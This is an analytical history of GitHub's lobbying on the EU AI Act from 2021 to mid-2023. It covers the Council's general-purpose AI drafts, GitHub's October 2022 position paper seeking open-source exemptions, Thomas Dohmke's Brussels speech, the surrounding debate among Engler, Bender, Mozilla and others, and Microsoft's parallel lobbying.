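# GitHub's lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2021 to mid-2023

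## How did the draft AI Act reach open-source developers, and when did GitHub get involved?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In the years between, companies, campaign groups and governments tried to change its wording. One of the companies was GitHub, a website on which programmers store, publish and jointly edit software. Its main concern was how the law would treat people who publish AI code and trained models openly, for anyone to use. (A trained model is the file of numbers that results from running a learning algorithm over data.)

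GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, had an obvious stake in the Act. In its October 2022 position paper, *EU AI Act*, GitHub reported more than 22 million developers in Europe and 83 million worldwide. Much of what they publish is open source, so anyone may use, change and pass on the code. AI researchers routinely use GitHub to publish the code behind their new papers, and some keep their smaller models there too. GitHub also develops AI itself and sells Copilot, an assistant that writes code.

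Two members of GitHub's policy staff recur in this history. Mike Linksvayer, the head of developer policy, came from Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used family of open licences. Open Future's *Open source is unavoidable* (2022) describes him as one of the key architects of that licensing system. Peter Cihon was senior policy manager by the time Tech Brew published *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access* (2023). GitHub had already lobbied in Brussels on the EU's Copyright Directive, on which work began in 2016. Early drafts would in effect have forced sites like GitHub to filter uploads. On its policy page, *Fighting for developers*, GitHub takes part of the credit for the final directive's exemption for "open source software developing and sharing platforms".

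### How an EU law is made

The Commission writes the proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, then amend it separately. Once each has settled its position, their negotiators meet privately with the Commission to agree on a common text, in meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both approve the result.

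In the Council, the government holding the presidency drafts the text, and the presidency changes hands every six months. Portugal chaired the first discussions of the AI Act in spring 2021. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic then wrote successive "compromise texts" and presented them to a working party of officials from all the member states. In Parliament, the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties jointly led the work. Anyone lobbying on the Act therefore had to follow two changing texts.

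### The provider and the person who uploads a model

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law, in which duties begin when somebody first supplies a product and fall mainly on the manufacturer. The AI Act's equivalent of the manufacturer is the "provider". The first Slovenian draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), reprints the Commission's definitions with the Council's changes marked. A provider was a person or body that developed an AI system, or had one developed, to place it on the market or put it into service under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Placing on the market meant making a system available in the EU for the first time, and making available meant any supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. Putting into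 service meant supplying a system for first use, either to somebody else or for the provider's own purposes.

The heaviest duties applied only to high-risk systems, which were those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or as safety components of regulated products. Providers of these systems had to manage risks, document the system, put it through a conformity assessment and keep the paperwork for ten years.

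Suppose a doctoral student trains a model that scores short texts and uploads it with the code. Charging nothing does not take her outside the definition. She is probably not engaged in commercial activity, though this is less clear for a start-up that gives a model away to attract customers. It is also unclear whether she has supplied an "AI system" at all, because the Commission's definition covered software that can generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and a model file does that only after somebody has loaded it into other software. If an employer later uses the model to rank job applicants, the result is a high-risk system, but the student never intended that purpose. A lawyer could have argued that she had no obligations under the draft, but would have had difficulty guaranteeing it.

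Recital 60 came closest to an answer. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They guide how its articles are read but create no duties themselves.) Under this recital, "relevant third parties", notably those involved in the sale and supply of software, software tools and components, pre-trained models and data, "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and users to help them comply. GitHub read this as clarifying that supplying such things does not in itself count as making an AI system available on the market. That reading is sensible, since a third party who helps the provider is presumably not the provider, but it is an inference from a sentence about cooperation. The recital also did not distinguish between software vendors and volunteers, so even on GitHub's reading, volunteers would be expected to help companies they did not know.

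The proposal might also have applied to GitHub itself. It placed some duties on "distributors", meaning anyone else in the supply chain who makes an AI system available in the EU, which could include a site where people download models.

### General-purpose AI in the Council

The Commission's scheme depended on each system having an intended purpose. Models that can translate, answer questions and recognise images have no single intended purpose, and over the next year the Council took two opposite positions on how to handle them.

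Slovenia's draft of 29 November 2021 added Article 52a, under which placing a general-purpose AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it would not by itself bring the system under the Act. Anyone who then used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. This was about as favourable as the law could be for a developer publishing a general model. The article covered both open-source and closed systems, so open-source developers needed no special exemption. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) recorded the change at the time. Open Future, a European group that works on open knowledge and digital policy, later co-signed a paper on the Act with GitHub.

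France reversed course on 13 May 2022. Its draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as image and speech recognition, question answering or translation. The definition applied however the provider supplied the system, "including as open source software". This wording expressly covered open-source developers, this time with duties attached.

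New Articles 4a to 4c placed duties on providers of general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them, which probably included any capable language model. The provider had to meet the high-risk requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, information for users, and accuracy and robustness. It also had to assess its own conformity, monitor the system after release, keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years and give downstream companies the information they needed. Under Article 4a(2), all this applied even where the provider supplied only a pre-trained model that the user would fine-tune (train further on other data). The supplier of a pre-trained model, who had seemed to be a third party under recital 60, was now a provider if the model was general enough.

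The French presidency argued, with some merit, that responsibilities should be split more fairly between those who make general-purpose systems and those who build high-risk products on them. The Slovenian text had put all the responsibilities on the companies building the products, although a company that adapts someone else's model may know little about the data behind it. The argument is weaker for open models, because their users can often inspect more, but openness varies widely and a published model does not always come with its training data.

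Micro, small and medium-sized enterprises were exempt from the new duties, but a university laboratory or a loose group of volunteers does not obviously count as an enterprise. A provider could also avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Because the exclusion would be in the instructions and not in the licence, a developer could in principle keep the licence open. But a provider who learned of significant misuse had to take "all necessary measures" to prevent more of it, and a provider cannot recall a model that others have already copied.

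The Czech presidency's third draft, dated 23 September 2022, mainly delayed the requirements for general-purpose systems. Under this draft, also issued as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the requirements would apply only after the Commission adopted an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation. The act would set out how they should apply in light of technical feasibility and an impact assessment. The draft also tightened the small-business exemption so that large companies could not use smaller partners to avoid the requirements. The definition kept the words "including as open source software", as GitHub noted in its position paper.

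The Council kept this approach in its final position, the "general approach", which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022. The text before them, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), gave the Commission up to 18 months after the Act's entry into force to adopt the implementing act. It kept Article 4a(2) on pre-trained models word for word from the French draft. It also expanded the list of requirements. France had picked out particular articles, but Article 4b now referred to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, for the Commission to adapt.

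Researchers fared a little better, because Slovenia had introduced an exclusion for research and development, on condition that the work did not lead to placing a system on the market. The Czech draft of September dropped the condition from the article, but a recital in the general approach effectively restored it, since a system that came out of research still had to comply once someone placed it on the market or put it into service. Open-source developers still did not know whether publishing a model counted as placing it on the market.

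Open Future complained in *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems* that the Commission and the Council had both ignored the danger of deterring open-source AI development. This is roughly right, though the small-business and research clauses would have spared some of these developers. Creative Commons asked for a tailored approach to the sharing and use of open-source tools in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022). The Council had settled its position a week after the launch of ChatGPT, as Shelley McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, noted in Fortune (2023). Parliament responded to the new chatbots in 2023 with separate rules for what it termed foundation models.

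### What GitHub did before October 2022

In its July 2023 post *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, GitHub wrote that it had represented the open-source community in EU deliberations since the Act was introduced in 2021. The post's examples are recommendations to Parliament, a speech by chief executive Thomas Dohmke, a coalition letter and McKinley's article. None of these is known to predate October 2022.

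For the earlier period, the claim rests on GitHub's own account. No GitHub submission to the Commission's 2021 consultation on the proposal has come to light, nor has a published meeting in its name or a separate GitHub entry in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of lobbyists. This does not rule out lobbying by GitHub, which could have worked through its parent, Microsoft. In September 2021, for example, Microsoft and GitHub (2021) sent a joint submission to a Canadian government consultation on copyright and AI. Microsoft's EU register entry, as reproduced in LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* (2024), includes artificial intelligence among the files the company follows. Among Microsoft's listed Commission meetings from mid-May 2022 onwards, the first with the AI Act as its stated subject took place on 2 March 2023. But for those years the list covers only meetings with commissioners,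 their close advisers and directors-general, and it names the officials present but not the Microsoft staff. It would not include a GitHub employee's conversation with a junior official or a parliamentary assistant.

In these months, GitHub's staff published mostly on subjects other than the AI Act. In December 2021 the company co-hosted a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting, on open source and "digital sovereignty", the idea that states should control the technology they depend on. In GitHub's report of the event, Cihon began by complaining that policymakers often overlook open source when they consider how to regulate technology, and also relayed Linksvayer's warning that hostility between states could cut off communities of programmers. The report does not mention the AI Act, and neither does Open Future's account of its conversation with Linksvayer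 about sovereignty on 27 January 2022. In that conversation, Linksvayer said that policymakers had not paid attention to open source, and that open-source communities had not paid attention to policy.

The earliest published reference to the Act by GitHub's policy staff seems to be Linksvayer's September 2022 essay, *OSI’s Deep Dive is an essential discussion on the future of AI*. He wrote it for the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. GitHub was sponsoring the Initiative's inquiry into AI, and the Initiative labelled the essay as sponsor opinion. Linksvayer pointed out that drafts of the Act referred to open-source AI although nobody had yet settled what the term meant. For ordinary software, the source code has to be open, but for a trained model it might be the model file, the training code, the training data or all of them. Linksvayer left that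 question to the community. An exemption for open-source AI would need a settled definition, since every developer hoping to benefit would have a reason to stretch the term. He also suggested that activists who had long relied on copyright licences might now have to argue about public regulation.

Even then, GitHub's public writing gave the AI Act little attention. GitHub's *The changing nature of governmental policies around open source* (2022), Linksvayer's review of the year, appeared on 9 November and mentioned the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, but not the AI Act. In an archived listing of GitHub's policy posts from December 2021 onwards, the first post devoted to the AI Act is GitHub's *Europe’s chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023), the text of Dohmke's Brussels speech of 3 February 2023. The blog's separate lists of posts by Linksvayer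 and Cihon go back further and contain no earlier one.

The first known document in which GitHub asked for specific changes to the Act is the position paper of 20 October 2022. It came late in the Council's work. The working party took up the fourth Czech draft five days later, and on 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously sent the final version to ministers. GitHub could still influence Parliament, whose lead committees did not expect to vote until early 2023.

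## What did GitHub ask lawmakers to change in October 2022?

GitHub's seven-page position paper of 20 October 2022 makes five recommendations, most of them with amended wording that a legislator could copy. Four address the Council's text, in the Czech presidency's draft of 23 September, and only the last builds on wording from Parliament, although GitHub later described them as recommendations to Parliament for a "tailored exemption". In February 2023, GitHub linked to the paper above the published text of its chief executive's Brussels speech.

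GitHub based all five recommendations on the view that publishing code or a model is different from supplying an AI system, and that only the supplier should have duties under the Act.

### Six layers of software

To explain the difference, GitHub divided the software behind an AI system into six layers.

| Layer | What it does | GitHub's example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Lets the system interact with its surroundings, for instance through a screen or command line | Streamlit |
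| Model serving and monitoring | Runs the model and supplies it with data | TensorFlow Serving |
| AI model | Holds the result of training an algorithm on data | GPT-NeoX |
| Training and evaluation | Manages the training and tests the model, for instance for bias | Sacred, Fairlearn |
| Algorithm selection | Specifies the algorithm to train | StyleGAN 2 |
| Infrastructure management | Spreads the computing work over many processors | Kubernetes |

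GitHub argued that an AI system needs several of these layers before anyone can put it into service, and that the code in any single layer, including the model, is therefore outside the Act.

The claim is hard to dispute for most of the layers. Nobody would call Kubernetes an AI system, even if a hospital used it to train a diagnostic model. The model layer is different because a model largely determines whether the finished system works well or discriminates, while a company can often replace the interface or the serving software. GitHub also presented its conclusion as a description of the existing draft, although Article 4a(2) of that draft expressly covered general-purpose systems in the form of pre-trained models. GitHub asked lawmakers to delete that paragraph, which it would have had little reason to do if the model layer had already been out of scope.

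### The five recommendations

GitHub first proposed changes to two recitals. Recital 6 explained the definition of an AI system, and GitHub wanted to add that code and model files, including pre-trained models, are not AI systems if they are "incapable of producing outputs directly". Recital 60 called for suppliers to help providers. GitHub wanted to limit this to sale and "commercial" supply, which would have exempted volunteers, and to make the help proportionate to risk.

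GitHub then asked lawmakers to clarify who counts as a distributor. It relied on the amended recitals, rather than a new definition, to show that a site hosting AI code does not make AI systems available on the market. It compared such sites to logistics companies that carry components between businesses. It also cited the Commission's proposal for a new Product Liability Directive, under which source code would not count as a product and platforms acting only as intermediaries would keep a conditional exemption from liability.

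The third request was an addition to Article 2(7), which excluded research and development. GitHub wanted the exclusion to apply to all such activity, "including the sharing of free and open source software code and AI models". In its explanation, GitHub also proposed the words "and resulting artifacts" but left them out of the suggested clause.

GitHub's fourth request was to delete Article 4a(2), on pre-trained models. It argued that fine-tuning is part of developing a system, so somebody who publishes a model for fine-tuning is still doing research and development. GitHub also thought that the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022, would make the article unnecessary. The directive would let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. GitHub argued that companies would therefore prefer well-documented models,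 so the Act did not need to regulate the people who published them. The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025, so this incentive never took effect.

Finally, GitHub asked for an open-source exemption. It wanted to add a recital modelled on the proposed Cyber Resilience Act and remove "including as open source software" from the definition of general-purpose AI systems. It adapted the exemption from an opinion by Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, whose advice to the two lead committees was not binding. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, was in charge of the opinion. The committee adopted it on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to one, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022).

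The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) contained a new Article 2(4a), which would have kept open-source AI systems outside the Act until someone put them into service or made them available for payment. Payment included fees for running the system as a service or for technical support. Under Article 23a, anyone who sold an open-source system, or a system derived from one, would take over the provider's duties. The original provider would no longer count as the provider but would still have to give the new one essential information on request.

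GitHub narrowed this exemption by adding high-risk systems to Article 2(4a), so that an open-source system supplied for a high-risk use would come under the Act even if it was free. It also widened the exemption by adding a clause that open-source developers "shall not have any duty to collaborate towards the provider". GitHub attributed both ideas to "text considered by Axel Voss", but they do not seem to come from his published amendments of June 2022. In Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)*, none of his amendments to Article 2 exempts open source, and his definition of general-purpose AI expressly includes it. GitHub had probably seen an unpublished draft, but it did not explain how.

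Under the limits GitHub accepted, the Act would still have covered anyone who charged for an open-source system or for technical support for it, and anyone who supplied a high-risk system for free. GitHub pointed out that companies would then have no "perverse incentive" to publish a system openly just to escape regulation. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the final Act's exemption for open-source systems also excludes high-risk uses.

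GitHub kept the committee's definition of "open source AI systems", which covered trained models and data under "open licenses" but did not define an open licence. The definition also treated a trained model as a kind of AI system, while GitHub proposed adding to recital 6 that it is not one. Lawyers often make alternative arguments that conflict like this, but the law would have contradicted itself if lawmakers had adopted both clauses.

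### A researcher publishes a language model

Suppose that a university researcher publishes the weights of a language model (the numbers that training produces) under an open licence and sells nothing. Under the Czech draft, a regulator would probably have decided that the weights were an AI system, although they do nothing until other software loads them. The Council of the European Union described a model in recital 6a of the draft as "a mathematical construct generating an output based on input data", and assumed in Article 4a(2) that a general-purpose system could take the form of a pre-trained model. A model that translates and answers questions would also have met the definition of a general-purpose AI system.

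The researcher's best defence was that she had not placed anything on the market, because that required supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. This defence would have been weaker if a company had paid for her computing or if her laboratory sold advice on using the model, and the draft's definitions did not settle such cases. A system could be put into service without any commercial activity, but only if it was supplied "for its intended purpose", and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose.

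The research exclusion clearly covered her training of the model, but under recital 12b it would not have helped her if publishing the model counted as placing it on the market. Article 2(6) separately excluded systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but a model that anyone can download for any purpose hardly fits that description.

Her position therefore depended almost entirely on the words "commercial activity". If she lost the argument over those words, she would owe the full duties of a general-purpose AI provider once the Commission had adapted the requirements. Excluding high-risk uses in her instructions would probably not have exempted her, because few people could honestly claim they had no sufficient reason to expect a language model to be misused.

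GitHub's amendments would have given her several defences. Under recital 6, the weights would not be an AI system, since they produce nothing directly. The exemption in Article 2(7) would cover sharing them. Without Article 4a(2), the draft would no longer expressly apply the general-purpose rules to pre-trained models. If a court rejected all these arguments, she could still rely on the open-source exemption, because she charged nothing and had not supplied the model as a high-risk system.

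If a recruitment firm downloaded the model and built software that ranks job applicants, the firm would be the provider of a high-risk system under GitHub's version, whether or not it charged for the software. It would have to show that it met the Act's requirements on data and documentation, even though it had never seen the model's training data and the researcher would have no duty to answer its questions.

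### How much would the changes have excluded?

The phrase "incapable of producing outputs directly" is the weakest drafting in the paper. No model file produces outputs by itself, so the recital, read literally, would have excluded every model, including the most capable commercial ones. But a programmer with a standard software library can load a published language model and generate text in a few lines of code, so a regulator could reasonably have concluded that such a model is, in practice, capable of producing outputs directly. The recital would then have excluded little more than training code and software tools, which were never at much risk of being regulated.

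GPT-NeoX, GitHub's own example of the model layer, shows the difficulty because its repository also contains a script for generating text. The Act might not have applied to a developer who published only the weights, but might have applied to one who added a script for convenience. A company could also have exploited the phrase by supplying the model and the loading software separately.

The recital also did not require an open licence. A company that sold model files for customers to run and fine-tune would have benefited as much as a researcher. Deleting Article 4a(2) would have helped both equally too, because it applied to open and closed models alike. The recital would have undermined the limit on paid-for systems that GitHub accepted in its open-source exemption, because a model that is not an AI system does not become one when a company charges for it. Companies that offered only remote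 access would have gained less from the recital, because a model running on their servers does produce outputs. GitHub had justified the deletion by citing the danger to researchers and individual developers who did not intend to become commercial suppliers. An exception for models shared openly and free of charge would have met that concern.

The request about distributors would have protected GitHub's own business. GitHub is a company, so its hosting is presumably a commercial activity even where it charges nothing. Under the Commission's proposal, a distributor of a high-risk system would have had to check that the system carried the conformity marking and came with the required documentation. GitHub could hardly have done this for everything its users uploaded. Smaller hosting sites would also have faced this problem, and a site that had to vet models might have just removed the doubtful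 ones, which would have hurt the developers who had published them.

GitHub's legal comparison was more selective. It quoted the passage of the Product Liability Directive proposal on platforms that act only as intermediaries, but left out the part that could make a platform liable like a distributor if it presents a product or enables a specific sale. GitHub quoted that part three months later, in *Making the Cyber Resilience Act work for open source software developers* (2023).

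### The Brookings argument and a reply

For the wider case against regulating open models, GitHub linked to *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022) by Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Engler argued that the Act would already regulate any model used in hiring or in a dangerous product, and that extra rules on releasing a model would add little safety and discourage developers from releasing models at all. Engler estimated that a leading general-purpose model might cost many millions of dollars to develop, and expected large companies to publish fewer of theirs as the models became more commercial. That would make the supply of open models more dependent on projects such as BLOOM, a language model for 46 human languages that more than 900 researchers developed using a French government supercomputer. Researchers had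 used open models to study bias, manipulation and AI's carbon emissions, and a model available only through a company's interface is harder to examine.

Engler considered two exemptions in the Council's text and found both inadequate. The exemption for models used only for research does not help developers who want people to use what they build. Another exempts developers who forbid misuse and manage to prevent it, but those who publish their models cannot monitor how people use them. Engler also feared that a company whose product had caused a disaster might sue the open-source developers behind the model. This fear is more speculative, because the Act relied on regulators to enforce it and did not itself create a right to damages. Brookings disclosed that Google was a donor, but Engler's article does not read as advocacy for Google, since his main worry was that large technology companies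 would gain more control over AI.

VentureBeat's *EU AI Act’s possible open-source regulation sparks Twitter debate* reported that Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, disagreed with Engler on Twitter. Bender, who acknowledged that she had not studied the Act, argued that only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. She also asked what would happen when private individuals downloaded a model such as the image generator Stable Diffusion and used it to flood online spaces with toxic content. A law that regulates only particular professional uses would not cover those individuals.

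Engler replied that he wanted to exempt publishing a model, not what people later did with it. He argued that meeting the EU's requirements would not make a model safe in malicious hands, and that developers could release it outside the EU anyway. Engler has the stronger case on malicious use, because documentation and accuracy requirements would not stop a determined abuser. His point about releasing models elsewhere is weaker, because if developers could avoid the rules that easily, the rules would also discourage them less than he feared.

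Bender's point about documentation is harder to answer, and it applies directly to GitHub's proposal that open-source developers should have no duty to help providers. The recruitment firm in the example needs facts about the training data that only the researcher has. Bender suggested that the law could forbid commercial products built on poorly documented models. GitHub preferred the AI Liability Directive, which would also have pushed companies away from such models, but only through the risk of losing a lawsuit. Both approaches depend on somebody publishing a well-documented model that companies can choose.

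Alek Tarkowski, an advocate of openness and director of strategy at Open Future, found the Brookings article incomplete. In a mailing-list message of 5 October 2022, he accepted Engler's case for the value of open-source models but saw no explanation of why they should escape regulation, beyond the general claim that regulation stifles innovation. This is a little harsh, because Engler had also argued that the Act would regulate dangerous uses anyway. In November, *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) developed that argument and criticised the EU for concentrating on one emerging type of model and not on how high-risk models are deployed.

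### The Cyber Resilience Act as a model

In October 2022, GitHub wanted the AI Act to follow recital 10 of the proposed Cyber Resilience Act, which exempted free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Commercial activity could include charging for the software, charging for technical support, or making money from other services through a software platform. GitHub argued that "similar clarity" in the AI Act would give open-source communities the certainty they needed.

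By 23 January 2023, GitHub found the recital less clear than before. In its paper on the Cyber Resilience Act, GitHub called the recital a helpful starting point but said the scope of "commercial activity" was unclear, and proposed "paid or monetised product" instead. It also wanted to move the exemption into an article, for greater certainty. Its examples included NLnet Labs, a non-profit that writes open-source software and sells support for it, and GitHub Sponsors, GitHub's own programme for giving money to developers. In March, GitHub's *Partnering with EU policymakers to ensure the Cyber Resilience Act works* went further and called a partial exemption "not enough". The difficulty was that "non-commercial" is hard to define, because people write open-source software in companies, universities, governments and their spare time, some for pay and some not.

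GitHub's later view is more convincing than its October paper, which recommended a recital built on a term that GitHub soon found too vague. The AI Act proposal already used the same term to determine whether the researcher had placed her model on the market. GitHub was also inconsistent about technical support. In October it accepted that selling support for an open-source AI system would bring the system under the AI Act, but in January it asked for support, consulting and sponsorship to stay outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Haste may partly explain this. The Cyber Resilience Act proposal was only five weeks old when GitHub cited it, and open-source organisations had since raised objections.

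GitHub's position on hosting platforms did not change, but in its January paper it specified more carefully which ones should count as distributors. It conceded that app stores and other channels for finished software could reasonably count, but asked lawmakers to exclude sites that support software development, including package managers such as npm, which GitHub runs and programmers use to download components. It also distinguished products, such as GitHub Enterprise Server, which business customers run on their own machines, from components, such as libgit2, which other software uses for version control. The October paper had offered no comparable test for deciding when an AI model had become a finished product.

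## What did GitHub's chief executive ask for in Brussels?

Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief executive, argued for an open-source exemption from the AI Act at the EU Open Source Policy Summit in Brussels on 3 February 2023. He said it was his first speech on public policy. The prepared text, which GitHub published on its blog, mentions none of the Act's articles or recitals.

Dohmke began with open source in general. Many people had expected it to fail in the 1990s, but governments and companies had come to rely on it. He argued that open source was the first great change in how people make software, and that AI, the second, depended on it. Nearly all AI used PyTorch or TensorFlow, two open-source toolkits for building models, and other open-source tools had long helped developers reduce bias.

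Dohmke, who grew up in East Berlin and lives in the United States, conceded that the common view of technology as a race between America and China was often true. As a counterexample, he cited Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich released it in August 2022, with support from an open-source collective, a German non-profit and two companies. Other developers then made it efficient enough to run on a phone.

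Near the end of his remarks, Dohmke asked that open-source developers "be exempt from the AI Act" and that the burden fall on "entities shipping products". He said open-source developers are often volunteers and have no compliance departments.

The point about compliance is a good one for a student who gives away code, but "volunteers" poorly describes the people behind Dohmke's own examples. PyTorch came from Facebook, TensorFlow came from Google, and Stable Diffusion had two companies behind it. GitHub itself acknowledged the following month that some people write open-source software for pay. The argument that volunteers cannot afford lawyers does not justify exempting Google. Dohmke would have needed a different argument for that, perhaps that everyone benefits from what Google publishes.

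### The figures in the speech

Dohmke said that open-source software contributes "up to 95 billion" to the EU's GDP, as much as air and water transport combined. He cited a 2021 study by OpenForum Europe, an open-technology think tank. His figure was the top of the €65–95 billion range that GitHub's position paper had quoted. *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence* (McKinley, 2023) gives 2018 as the year of the estimate, so the figure was five years old when Dohmke used it.

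The bigger problem is that the study measured open-source software of every kind, most of which the AI Act would not cover. Dohmke pointed out that it predated the wave of open-source AI, and took this as a sign that the real value was higher. The study's timing also makes the €95 billion figure very weak evidence of what Europe would lose if people stopped publishing AI models.

Dohmke's other large number was over 15 trillion added to the world economy by 2030. He cited only "estimates" for it and gave no currency. The figure probably comes from the consultancy PwC's 2017 forecast of up to $15.7 trillion. That forecast covered all AI, open and closed, so it does not show how much open-source developers would contribute.

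Dohmke's account of Stable Diffusion is broadly right. The two companies, Stability AI in London and Runway in New York, were both based outside the EU. He put the training cost at over €500,000, close to the $600,000 that Stability AI's chief executive gave at the time. He also mentioned "thousands of GPUs", the processors used for training. The developers' documentation lists 256, on Amazon's cloud in the eastern United States, though Stability AI had a cluster of about 4,000. The model is good evidence that European researchers can do leading work, but weaker evidence that the EU can supply the money and computers.

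### How far would the exemption have gone?

Dohmke's spoken demand was broader than the one in GitHub's position paper. The paper would have kept high-risk systems and paid-for systems under the Act, but Dohmke mentioned neither limit.

Suppose a volunteer writes a program that ranks job applicants and offers it free, under an open licence, for employers to use. Under the position paper, she would have to meet all the duties of a supplier of a high-risk system, but under Dohmke's speech she would be exempt as an open-source developer, unless giving away a finished program counts as "shipping" a product. A start-up that publishes a model openly and sells technical support for it would also have come under the Act on the paper's terms, but it is hard to tell whether it would have on Dohmke's.

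GitHub later wrote that the speech "built on" its recommendations for a tailored exemption. That is partly fair, because speeches simplify and the blog version linked to the paper. But someone who only listened to the speech would have heard a request for a general exemption.

Open Source For You's *GitHub CEO Explains Why The EU’s AI Act Should Not Apply* opened with the demand that the Act exempt open-source developers, and did not mention the limits in GitHub's paper. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site that relied on a TechCrunch report, changed the demand in its headline to an exemption for open-source software, which is a different request. A bank that uses an open-source model to assess borrowers would still have duties if the law exempted the model's developers, but could argue that it had none if the law exempted the software.

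Open Source For You also reported that Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, had just told Reuters that ChatGPT showed the need for robust rules. Dohmke was asking for an exemption while political support for regulation was growing.

Dohmke spoke about regulation again in June 2023 at Viva Technology, a trade fair in Paris. According to the interview summary in French Tech Journal's *Viva Tech* (2023), he argued that fear of AI could undermine its potential benefits, and worried that a rush to regulate would leave Europe behind. The summary does not mention an open-source exemption. He seems to have been concerned with regulation in general, whereas in February he had called the Act a chance to strengthen Europe's leadership. A month after the Paris interview, GitHub's chief legal officer, McKinley, sounded more favourable. She described the Act as an opportunity to get democratic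 oversight of AI right, and praised Parliament's version for protecting open-source developers while leaving compliance to those who build their components into applications.

### Could companies use open source to escape the Act?

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might avoid duties under the final Act, describes how an exemption for open-source work gives companies a reason to rearrange their projects to qualify. The exemption is meant to free developers from some regulation in return for publishing something useful to the public. A firm could claim the exemption but publish something of little value, a practice known as "open-washing". It could also publish something valuable so that outside programmers would build on its technology without pay, and then easily use the results in its own products.

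The limits in GitHub's position paper address the simplest form of abuse, a company giving away its hiring software to avoid the rules. They do less to stop a company from giving away a general model to get free labour. Such a company could charge nothing for the model or for support and earn its money from other products. It is debatable whether this is abuse, since the public does get the model. Because GitHub had not defined an open licence, a company could also have claimed the exemption while restricting what others did with its work.

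None of this helps the speech. Without the paper's limits, Dohmke's exemption would have been open to the simplest abuse as well.

### Can the harm begin with the model?

Dohmke wanted to regulate products, which assumes that the product is the right place to prevent harm. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) shows that this assumption can fail, because a capable attacker can download an open system, disable its safety features and adapt it for malicious purposes. In that case, there may never be a product or a company that ships one. The paper concludes that the final Act's open-source exceptions weakened its protection against risk.

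Other critics were more concerned with flaws that pass from a model into everything built on it. If a language model learns prejudice from its training text, a company that adapts it for recruitment may inherit the prejudice. In April 2023, a group led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and several others published a brief on general-purpose AI. According to the Mozilla Foundation, they wanted the EU to regulate it throughout its life cycle and not to exempt the original developers. Another 57 people and institutions signed the brief. One of its leaders was Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and signed GitHub's coalition letter the same month, so evidently one could support open models and still want duties on their developers.

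GitHub came closest to replying in that letter, which Open Future (2023) published. The signatories agreed that general-purpose AI needs careful scrutiny, and argued that open research lets people outside the companies carry it out. This reasonably addresses the concern about prejudice, because anyone can test a published model, but not the concern about attackers, who benefit from the same access. As Engler had argued in 2022, the Council's requirements on documentation and risk management would not have stopped them either.

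The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had already proposed a compromise in November 2022, which Open Future's *Mozilla position paper on AI Act and GPAI* (2022) quotes. Open general-purpose models would be exempt from the rules if their developers did not offer them as a commercial service and made available the information that companies downstream needed to comply. GitHub's paper would have freed developers from any duty to help those companies. The practical difference may have been small for well-run projects. McKinley praised model cards and datasheets, short documents that describe a model or a dataset, as inventions of the open-source community, and was glad that Parliament's text encouraged developers to write them. Mozilla would have made providing such information a condition of the exemption, which seems the better rule for the reason Bender had given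 in 2022.

### Microsoft's own lobbying

GitHub spoke for volunteers while its parent company, Microsoft, lobbied on the same part of the law. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) reconstructs much of this from documents released under freedom-of-information rules. Schyns wrote it for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so her interpretation is hostile, but she quotes the documents. Within days of the April 2021 proposal, Microsoft asked the Commission for a meeting. In July, its lobbyists spoke with Roberto Viola, who ran the department in charge of the Act, about the Act's possible effect on start-ups and small firms.

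In autumn 2022, Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that it saw "no need" for a specific section on general-purpose AI. It argued that nobody could meet the high-risk requirements without knowing what a tool was for. By mid-January 2023, members of the European Parliament had recorded 14 meetings with Microsoft about AI, according to Schyns. Only Google and BEUC, a consumer organisation, had more. The true numbers were probably higher, since most members did not have to report their meetings.

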